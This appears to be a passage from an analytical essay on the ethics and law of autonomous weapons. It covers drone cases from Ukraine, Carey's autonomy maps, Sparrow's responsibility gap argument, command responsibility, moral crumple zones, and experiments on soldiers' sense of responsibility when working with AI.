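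Target lock lets a drone complete attacks that it would have to abandon under an abort rule, but in the street case it could kill the man with the drainpipe. The controller marks him while the pipe is on his shoulder. The drone loses contact with her 300 metres from him, so when he lowers the pipe, she can't see it or stop the attack. An army could reduce this risk by allowing machine guidance only where passers-by are unlikely and requiring the drone to abort elsewhere.

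Advance limits rely the most on judgements made before anyone has seen the scene. In his foreword to a US Army War College monograph by Deveraux (2026), C. Anthony Pfaff treats "figuring out when, where, and how" to use autonomous weapons as one of the most important parts of adopting them. The weapons control statuses used in air defence are a simple version of advance limits. How much such limits protect people depends on how narrow they are, as two reported uses in Ukraine illustrate.

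Around 2024, Ukraine tested ten quadcopters with almost no limits on them within their area, according to the drone maker Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who supplied the technology. They flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then began looking for targets without any link to a person. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tyson, 2026). Operators later sent a piloted drone, which found several dead soldiers and a damaged truck. TSN's *Как украинские дроны с ШИ впервые в истории сами решили убить оккупантов*, citing a *New Scientist* article, reports that Kokhanovskyy was not there, that no video of the attack exists, and that Ukraine's defence ministry did not answer questions about it. If his account is true, nobody can know whether any of the soldiers was trying to surrender.

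On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing three civilians. Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage said that operators had sent the drone to that station and that software trained to recognise propane tanks chose the target in the final stretch of the flight. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026), which retells a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the drone failed to get round a building and blew up short of the tanks. This account of how the drone worked comes from one side in the war. Ukrainian experts have also found small Nvidia computers in the wreckage of other Russian drones that had no antennas for remote control. If the Zaporizhzhia drone was built the same way, nobody could have called it off.

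A pilot might also have hit the building, so the deaths do not show that the software was poor at recognising objects. The more basic mistake was sending an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. If the station had no military use, the people who chose it had already made the attack unlawful, and a better camera or a more capable machine would not have changed that.

### Carey's battlefield maps

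Carey argues that human approval of each attack needs a communications link, time to decide and an operator with spare attention, and that the war in Ukraine undermines all three. He accepts that approval can still work where conditions allow, and that fibre-optic drones have a link nobody can jam. But he concludes that approval cannot be the *main* safeguard, because electronic warfare removes the conditions it needs. He also argues that having a safeguard that works only in ideal conditions is worse than having none.

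The National Guard's figures count against that last claim. If 70% of the drones a frontline force uses have cables, their pilots can often keep control in conditions that are far from ideal. But cables preserve human approval only at short range and with about one pilot for each drone. They do not help a commander who wants one person to supervise fifty aircraft, or who wants to attack something 100 kilometres away.

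He proposes that commanders make their judgements about places instead. Before a mission, a commander divides the area into cells on a map, classifies the risk in each, and limits how much autonomy a weapon may have there and for how long. Each type of weapon also has a certified rating for how reliably it can carry out a given program (its permitted targets, rules of engagement and level of autonomy). In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a weapon rated for attacking tanks might be allowed to attack them without approval between noon and one o'clock. In a cell with a hospital, only a weapon with a higher rating could choose targets, and any other would need direct human control.

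The drone carries the map and a clock, so it can change its behaviour at a boundary without receiving a message. When the time runs out, it switches to its most restrictive mode. Its estimate of its position drifts if the enemy jams satellite navigation, and Carey would bar it from operating autonomously in cells that require more accuracy than it has. If the error grows by 2% of the distance flown, a drone could be 400 metres off after 20 kilometres, and a cell boundary 200 metres from a hospital could not be relied on to protect it.

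In a town, his proposal may have the same effect as the abort rule. If the map requires direct human control over the street where the man is carrying the tube, and the controller at the command post loses her link, the drone is not allowed to attack. To go ahead, she needs a cable or someone nearby who has one. The map makes the most difference in empty country, where the case for presence was already weakest.

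It is hard to know which cells are empty. Infiltration has left Russian and Ukrainian positions intermixed across the kill zone, according to ISW's *Ukraine's Intermediate Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks*, so a cell without friendly troops in the morning may contain some by midday. Civilians live there too. Levytska mentions that soldiers used a ground robot to bring four of them, one injured, out of the contested zone near Lyman. If someone had marked their cell as empty, a drone that could recognise only a few types of target might have attacked their vehicle.

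Carey rejects relying on program selection alone partly because a commander cannot change a program when communications fail. His maps have the same defect. If a family drives into a cell at ten past twelve, a commander who learns of it at quarter past cannot redraw the map inside a jammed drone. The map's expiry limits the damage, so the plan depends heavily on short windows, which also give the drone less time to find anything.

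The ratings would also be hard to keep up to date. Soldiers in Ukraine modify weapons so quickly that the pace would strain American review procedures, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. A rating based on last month's software is little guide to how a drone will perform after a workshop behind the front altered it yesterday. Carey acknowledges that certification will never be perfect and that keeping the map right as the battle moves is "the real work". His approach would still produce a record of who classified each cell, when and on what grounds, which investigators could examine after a wrongful strike.

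### Whether to launch a weapon nobody can supervise

A critic can reply that if nobody can supervise a weapon, nobody should launch it. A model of command in INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* comes close to this position, since it would require immediate human evaluation and approval for choosing targets and attacking them. On that view, jamming is a reason to hold fire. Carey's evidence that approval often fails does not refute this objection, because the failure of a safeguard doesn't by itself justify the activity it was meant to make safe.

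Taken literally, the rule would also prohibit much older weapons. Nobody supervises an artillery shell in flight. According to CNAS (2021), an American defence think tank, heat-seeking missiles that guide themselves after launch entered combat in 1958, and the United States later developed munitions that release several smaller ones over a group of targets, with each smaller munition picking its own target. A critic who would allow the shell but prohibit an autonomous weapon that is out of contact needs to explain the difference, although long use does not prove that the older weapons are acceptable.

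The best explanation is how much remains undecided when human control ends. A gunner knows roughly where and when a shell will land, but someone who releases a drone to search a town for an hour does not know whom it will attack, and most of what could make the attack wrong has not happened yet. Under this narrower rule, the acceptable gap between the end of human control and the attack depends on how quickly the scene can change and what the weapon might mistake for a target. A gap of eleven seconds may be acceptable when the target is a tank in a field but too long when it is a man in a busy street.

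The rule should also account for what happens if nobody launches. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor destroys incoming drones without a person approving each interception, and The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could cause more deaths. The incoming drones carry no crew, so the interceptor's main risks are debris and misidentified aircraft. Holding fire in the street can also lead to deaths, since the man may have a launcher and is facing a doorway with soldiers in it. But those soldiers can take cover, or look at him themselves and report back, although a drone that has lost its link can't use their report.

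## Who answers for force that a machine initiates

A drone that has lost contact with its operators can misclassify a drainpipe as a weapon and kill the man carrying it when no one is able to intervene. When his family ask who is responsible, they may want to know what caused his death, who deserves blame, whom a court can punish, or who owes them an explanation and compensation. These questions can have different answers, and some may not have an answer.

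### Cause, blame, liability and redress

The drone caused the death, but causing harm is different from being to blame for it. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, a 2026 article, gives the example of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. She isn't morally responsible because she cannot yet act on moral principles. Her parents may have to pay for the plate even if they were watching her as closely as anyone could.

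A person deserves blame only if they can act on moral reasons and had some knowledge of what was happening and some control over it. Criminal liability also requires that the person's conduct fit an offence, usually one that involves intent or recklessness. Someone can owe an explanation or money without meeting either set of conditions.

After the Kunduz hospital strike, US Central Command found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It did not call the strike a war crime, because nobody had meant to attack a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted none. It paid families $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured, and gave them a partly redacted explanation.

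A responsibility gap is a wrongful harm for which no one can fairly be blamed. An army can still compensate the victim's family, but doing so does not make anyone guilty.

### Sparrow's argument

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft is working properly and has identified the soldiers correctly, but it kills them because it calculates that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal, but Sparrow argues that nobody can fairly be held responsible when the aircraft does it.

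1. An army may use a weapon in a just war only if someone can fairly take the blame when it kills wrongfully.
2. The programmers cannot, if they warned the buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets. They also could not predict what it would do after learning from experience.
3. The commander cannot, because the more the weapon chooses for itself, the less its choices are his.
4. The machine cannot, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
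5. Therefore armies may not use such weapons.

Sparrow bases the first step on respect. He thinks the least an army owes its enemies is that someone accept responsibility for their deaths. But wars already include wrongful deaths for which nobody is to blame. A rifleman may take every care anyone could ask of him and still shoot the man with the drainpipe. To exclude autonomous weapons but not riflemen, Sparrow needs a narrower requirement, that a person choose the target and that others can examine that choice for carelessness or malice.

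The third step depends on how sophisticated the weapon is. Sparrow had in mind machines with something like beliefs and values. Today's drones are much simpler, and software that searches for propane tanks has no motives that could conflict with its commander's. Individual mistakes can still be hard to predict, such as which pipe the software will mistake for a launcher.

### The soldier's share

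The title of Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* refers to the part of the responsibility that would normally fall on whoever pulls the trigger. Schieman argues that none of it disappears when a machine fires, because an autonomous weapon is a sophisticated tool and people remain responsible for where, when and how they use their tools.

His main example is the US Navy's Captor, an undersea mine from the 1970s that released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. Captor could do nothing else, so commanders had to lay it where civilian ships were unlikely to pass, and only when there was a good reason to sink submarines.

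Schieman also discusses Steven Green, the infantryman who compared killing people to squashing an ant. In 2006 Green and other soldiers raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old Iraqi girl and killed her parents and six-year-old sister. Green had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman holds Green fully to blame for the murders, and also blames the leaders who kept him on duty when they should have known he could not tell fighters from civilians. An officer who deploys a weapon that cannot tell them apart would be at fault for the same reason.

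This comparison works when there were warning signs, but a weapon that has passed its tests may show none. Also, Green himself still had to answer for the killings when his leaders were blamed for negligence, but after a machine's attack, negligence may be the only thing anyone can be blamed for.

A commander is responsible for using a weapon that might do harm, but it is less clear that he takes on all the responsibility a human pilot would have had for the harm itself. Oimann and Salatino (2025), who compare the doctrine of command responsibility with psychological research, call the remainder residual responsibility. They also report a reply by the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, who deny that any responsibility is missing, because the blame a pilot would have deserved doesn't determine how much blame someone must deserve when there was no pilot. This seems right. If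 nobody made the pilot's choice, nobody needs to bear the guilt for it, though people may well deserve blame for deciding to do without a pilot.

### Taking a known risk

In trend's *KI im Krieg*, the ethicist Benedikt Bussmann is asked about the drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. He would hold responsible those who launched the system knowing that they could not fully control it, but he also wants everyone involved, including the programmers, to work out their own responsibilities. His argument is a good one, even though he recently joined the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, which has an interest in placing responsibility mainly on whoever launches a weapon.

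Suppose tests show that at dusk, one in fifty of the people whom the software labels as carrying a rocket launcher is carrying something else. A commander who lets drones attack a hundred people with that label should expect about two wrongful deaths, with an 87% chance of at least one. He could not have known that a particular man carrying a drainpipe would be killed, but he knew that someone like that man probably would be, so he cannot call the death unforeseeable.

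A commander who cannot estimate a weapon's error rate is still responsible for using it. In the DKI APCSS chapter on responsibility, Lukas Filler argues that nobody may ethically or legally use a system whose behaviour they cannot reliably understand in the setting where they mean to use it. A commander who releases an unpredictable weapon near people answers for that decision, just as he answers for the foreseeable mistakes of a predictable one.

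Schieman suggests that commanders treat capable weapons as the law treats teenagers, who get some adult permissions but fewer than many could handle. The US Navy already does something similar with Aegis. It generally keeps the fully automatic mode for last-ditch defence against incoming missiles, which fly very differently from airliners, and leaves decisions about more distant targets to a person.

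These arguments cover most wrongful strikes, including the one Sparrow describes if anyone had reason to expect it. They do not cover a strike by a weapon that passed careful tests, stayed within sensible limits and then failed in a way nobody had reason to expect.

### Accepting blame in advance

Some philosophers would resolve those remaining cases by having someone volunteer to take responsibility. In 2015 Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person could agree beforehand to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does, which Oimann and Salatino call a "blank check". *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* applies a related idea to decisions about going to war, where one actor would take responsibility for a machine's decisions.

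A general who signs for a drone may take on a duty to explain its attacks, apologise for them, and resign if they go badly wrong, in the way that agreeing to pay someone else's debt makes you liable for the money. But agreeing to go to prison for someone else's murder does not make you a murderer. Similarly, if the general could neither foresee nor prevent a particular attack, his signature does not make him deserve blame for it. He might deserve blame for signing, but only if he should have known that the weapon was too unpredictable to use.

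People are often blamed for bad luck, but this does not show that luck can create blame where there was no fault. Suppose two commanders release identical drones at dusk with the same reckless settings. In one town the street is empty, and in the other the drone kills a man. Most people would blame the second commander more, although both made the same choice. Philosophers call this moral luck. Luck may increase the second commander's blame, but both commanders were already at fault for being reckless.

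Schieman anticipates the complaint that it is unfair to blame commanders for what their machines do, and is inclined to answer "so much the worse for fairness". He may be right about the demands of the job. An army may want to dismiss any commander whose weapons kill civilians, so that all commanders take more care. But this reason for dismissing a commander doesn't show that he deserves contempt or a prison sentence.

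### Command responsibility

Many lawyers and philosophers who want to close the gap turn to command responsibility, which makes a commander legally liable for subordinates' crimes that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The best-known case is that of Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose troops committed atrocities in the Philippines during the Second World War. An American military commission sentenced him to death without evidence that he had ordered the crimes or known about them. Yamashita said that broken communications had kept him from controlling his men. The US Supreme Court upheld the commission's authority, with two justices dissenting.

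Later treaties and tribunals set out the requirements more carefully. Each requirement makes sense for a human subordinate, but some have no clear equivalent for a weapon.

| What a prosecutor must show | With a human subordinate | With an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| The commander had effective control | He could give orders and enforce them | He could set limits, and recall the weapon while its link worked |
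| The subordinate committed a crime | A person acted with the required intent or knowledge | A machine has no guilty mind, so it commits no crime |
| The commander knew or should have known | He had reports, complaints or a record of misconduct | He had test results and reports of past errors |
| He failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it | He could stop the soldier or have him prosecuted | He could restrict or withdraw the weapon, but not punish it |

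The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court also requires that the crime result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. The main obstacle is the requirement in the second row of the table. Command responsibility makes a commander liable in connection with somebody else's crime, and a drone that bombs surrendering soldiers has not committed a crime. A court that dropped this requirement would be creating a new offence, something like negligently releasing a dangerous weapon. Legislatures could create such an offence, but prosecutors cannot do so merely by calling the drone a subordinate.

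The doctrine of command responsibility still applies to the people who work with the machine. If an officer deliberately deletes a hospital from a drone's no-strike list, the officer may have committed a war crime, and a superior who knew and did nothing may be liable for it. Prosecutors do not need the doctrine if a commander sends a drone into a market to kill shoppers, because the commander is using the drone to commit the crime himself.

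Yamashita argued that he could not reach his men, and a commander whose drone loses contact could offer a similar defence. But a commander who expects jamming can choose between a drone that aborts and one that continues, whereas Yamashita did not choose how his men would behave once he lost contact with them.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes the opposite error, in which blame falls on someone who had little control over what happened. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the operator can absorb blame and so protect the reputation of the technology and of those who built it.

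One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced the flow of cooling water, mistakes that the panel's designers had made likely.

The person blamed when an automated system fails may be partly at fault. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The safety driver had been streaming a television programme on her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking and relied on one person to stay alert through hours of monotonous driving, but prosecutors did not charge the company.

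A forward soldier with only nominal authority over a weapon is easy to blame for what it does. Suppose the controller in the doorway radios her objection and it arrives after the missile. An inquiry would find in the log that a trained soldier stood sixty metres from the man and that headquarters received no objection in time. A careless inquiry could conclude that she was slow. The army could also cite her presence to claim that a human had overseen the strike. People who want a soldier forward as a moral safeguard therefore need to ensure that she can stop the weapon.

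Remote operators can also be held to account, because the log records their names too. The naming requirement in H.R. 9729 is fair only if the people named also get the means to control the strike. In the DKI APCSS chapter, Filler warns of "moral car washing", where senior leaders claim they lacked knowledge or control, so that accountability falls on the lower ranks.

Operators can also abuse the claim that their authority was nominal. Someone who had four minutes, three camera angles and a working veto cannot escape blame that way. Investigators have to establish what the operator could see and do at the time before they decide what she should have done.

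### One strike and four people

Suppose the drone kills the man with the drainpipe, and an inquiry questions four people. One is the designer who trained the recognition software. His tests showed that it often mistook pipes for launchers when the sun was low. He reported this on page forty of the technical manual but left it out of the two-page summary for commanders.

The commander read only the summary. He allowed drones to attack anyone in the street whom the software labelled as carrying a launcher, unless headquarters objected within ten seconds. He chose ten seconds because rocket crews had been escaping, even though his signals officer had told him that messages from the street took about thirty seconds.

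The remote approver had one narrow picture and could not tell what the man was carrying. She did not press "reject". The soldier in the doorway saw brackets on the tube, realised it was a drainpipe and radioed at once, but the drone fired before his message reached headquarters.

| Person | What he or she knew | What he or she could stop | What he or she owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | That low sun made the software confuse pipes with launchers | Use at dusk, by putting the warning in the summary or disabling the label | The full test results, a correction and an apology |
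| Commander | That a warning from the street would arrive too late | The whole arrangement, before any drone took off | An explanation, an apology, new limits and acceptance of discipline |
| Remote approver | The software's label and what little the picture showed | This strike, but without the means to judge it | A truthful account, including that she could not tell |
| Soldier at the scene | That the man was carrying a pipe | Nothing in the time available | A report of what he saw, and help for the victim if he can safely give it |

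The commander deserves the most blame, because he knew the fact that made the soldier useless as a safeguard. If the drone had waited forty seconds, the soldier's message would have saved the man despite the designer's omission. The designer is also to blame, because anyone writing a summary for commanders should expect some of them to read only the summary.

The approver is harder to judge. She knew she was unsure about this target, so if her orders let her reject doubtful targets, she should have rejected it. If her orders let her reject only targets she could positively clear, the commander had already decided that doubtful ones would be attacked. Even then, she could have told him beforehand that she could not do the job, and she bears some blame if she kept quiet through weeks of similar decisions.

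The soldier bears no blame. If he had recognised the pipe and said nothing because he wanted revenge, he would deserve blame for being willing to let the man die, even though the man would have died at the same moment whatever the soldier said.

The designer's failure does not reduce the commander's blame, because the four are not dividing a fixed amount. Sharing responsibility becomes a problem when everyone's contribution is small and reasonable. If forty people each accept an independent 1% chance of a fatal error, the chance of at least one such error is about a third. Each may have made a defensible choice, so the fault lies with whoever had the job of adding up the risks, who in an army is usually a commander.

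The state should compensate the family because it sent the weapon, and none of the four should have to pay personally. This holds even if the designer's warning was prominent, the commander allowed plenty of time, the approver looked carefully and the software failed because of a freak reflection. In that case nobody is to blame and the responsibility gap is real, but it is no larger than the gap left by a careful rifleman's mistake.

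### What remains with the people who decide

Filler would resist calling even that a gap in accountability. He argues that any such gap comes from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice, not from the technology itself. He compares commanders to a warship captain who is asleep when her ship collides with another vessel. The navy may relieve her of command even though she was not on the bridge, because she was responsible for building a crew that could sail safely without her.

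This is persuasive where the captain trained her crew badly. If she trained them well and the accident was a fluke, relieving her may keep other captains careful, but it doesn't show that she did anything wrong. Filler partly allows for this when he says that navies do not punish leaders for every failure. His stronger claim is that a commander who delegates an attack keeps the duty to answer for it, whether or not anyone deserves blame.

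Filler connects that duty with Michael Walzer's *Political Action* (1973), which imagines a politician who opposes torture but orders it because a captured rebel may know where bombs are hidden in a city's apartment buildings. Walzer thinks the order may be right and the politician still guilty of a wrong. A good politician would know and feel this guilt, and one who felt nothing would be a fanatic or a hypocrite. Filler calls what is left after such a choice a "moral remainder", and worries that confidence scores and approval screens will help commanders overlook it.

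Walzer's case fits the commander better than the other three, because the commander knowingly accepted that somebody innocent would probably die under his limits. He would have something to feel guilty about even if those limits had been reasonable and had saved many soldiers. Walzer's politician also never enters the torture chamber, so this kind of guilt does not depend on being at the scene. Filler adds that refusing to use AI can leave a moral remainder too, if AI would have spared civilians who were then killed through a slower or less accurate human process.

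Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, agrees that responsibility in war remains human but is less hopeful that better procedures can repair it. She traces the word to the Latin for pledging something in return, and infers that being responsible means answering to other people. People affected by an attack must count as human beings, not as abstract recipients of violence or as data. She thinks efforts to build "responsible AI" have focused on legal compliance, although lawful acts can be unethical. She would ask whether current conduct is leading to a more violent future, rather than how to make weapons comply.

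A word's origin cannot prove what people owe each other, but her account explains something that a search for culprits misses. The man's family may care less about whether the designer or the commander was more at fault than about whether anyone will face them and explain what happened. A flight log can help, but a person has to give the explanation. The commander can do that from another city, provided the family can reach him and he has to reply. The soldier in the doorway could not prevent the death, but he has a particular part in the explanation because only he can say how obvious it was that the tube was a drainpipe.

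### Moral injury

People can also suffer from feeling responsible when they do not deserve blame. Moral injury is damage to someone's conscience from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. The soldier in the doorway witnessed the killing and failed to prevent it.

Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, thinks that people who fight alongside machines may become morally enmeshed with them and feel that the machines' acts are partly their own. Bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots and held funerals for them, and some asked technicians to repair a damaged robot without replacing its parts, so that it would stay the same robot. Alexander doubts that autonomous weapons will reduce moral injury by relieving soldiers of the killing, as some writers expect, or that soldiers will stop caring about the killing, as others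 fear.

He also uses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child who darts into the road. The driver is not at fault, and other people should tell him so. But they would think something was wrong with him if he agreed at once and felt nothing more. An operator whose weapon kills the wrong man may react as the driver does.

Alexander presents this as a theoretical exploration and acknowledges that the only existing data come from drone crews, who control their own weapons. The funerals are good evidence that soldiers become attached to robots, but weaker evidence that soldiers would feel guilty about what a robot did, because a bomb-disposal robot is not built to kill.

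Lack of control could itself harm operators. *Why moral injury could be a signature wound of the AI battlefield* (Campbell, 2026) quotes Jesse Kirkpatrick, who studies military ethics at George Mason University, as saying that moral injury might arise from "nominal responsibility without genuine control". He also said that nobody yet knows whether AI increases moral injury. If he is right about the mechanism, making an operator the moral crumple zone would injure her twice, because the official inquiry would confirm what she already feared about herself.

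### Experiments on felt responsibility

Psychologists study a related feeling called the sense of agency, the awareness of being the author of one's own actions. They often measure it by asking people to estimate the time between a key press and a tone. People tend to judge the interval to be shorter when they press the key themselves than when something else moves their hand.

Emilie Caspar and colleagues used this method with military personnel in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (2020). In the experiment, which involved no AI, participants either chose whether to give another person a painful shock for money or followed an order to do so. Those lower in the military hierarchy tended to have a weak sense of agency even when they chose freely, while trained officers had a stronger one.

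Oimann and Salatino describe two further experiments by Caspar's group. In one, volunteers took turns ordering and delivering shocks. People in both roles had a weaker sense of agency than when one person chose and acted alone. In the other, brain areas associated with empathy were more active in people who delivered the shock than in people who ordered it, although both had been free to decide. This should worry defenders of the authority position, because the person with the power to decide may feel the decision less than the person who carries it out. But brain activity is only an indirect sign of feeling, and an order-giver may still judge well.

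In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Adriana Salatino and colleagues had military cadets play drone operators who weighed enemy targets against possible harm to civilians. The cadets worked without AI, with an aggressive AI or with a cautious one. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases. The cadets rated themselves less responsible when working with either AI, though a timing measure showed a stronger sense of agency in the difficult cases.

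In Caspar's second experiment, by contrast, people who gave orders rated themselves more responsible when a robot carried them out than when a person did. The two results may be compatible, because someone who commands a robot has no other person to share the act with, while someone who takes an AI's advice can feel that the adviser shared the decision. If so, software that recommends targets could weaken an officer's feeling of responsibility more than a weapon she sends out herself would.

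In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's story in which either a human or an AI pilot bombs surrendering soldiers. Oimann and Salatino report that participants held a general who sent the AI at least as responsible as one who sent the human, but less responsible than the human pilot. Many were also willing to blame the AI. That willingness could help a general avoid questions by shifting blame from the people who chose to use the machine to the machine itself.

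Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied how much an adviser can influence a judgement that someone else must answer for. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked with either a robot or a human assistant, then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imagined war. When the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their answers. When the same assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

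The study did not measure how responsible the cadets felt, and it had no group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. But if advice did change the minds of nearly half of them, whoever decides what a military adviser recommends has a part in the resulting deaths. The designer in the drainpipe case could not excuse himself by saying his software only made a suggestion.
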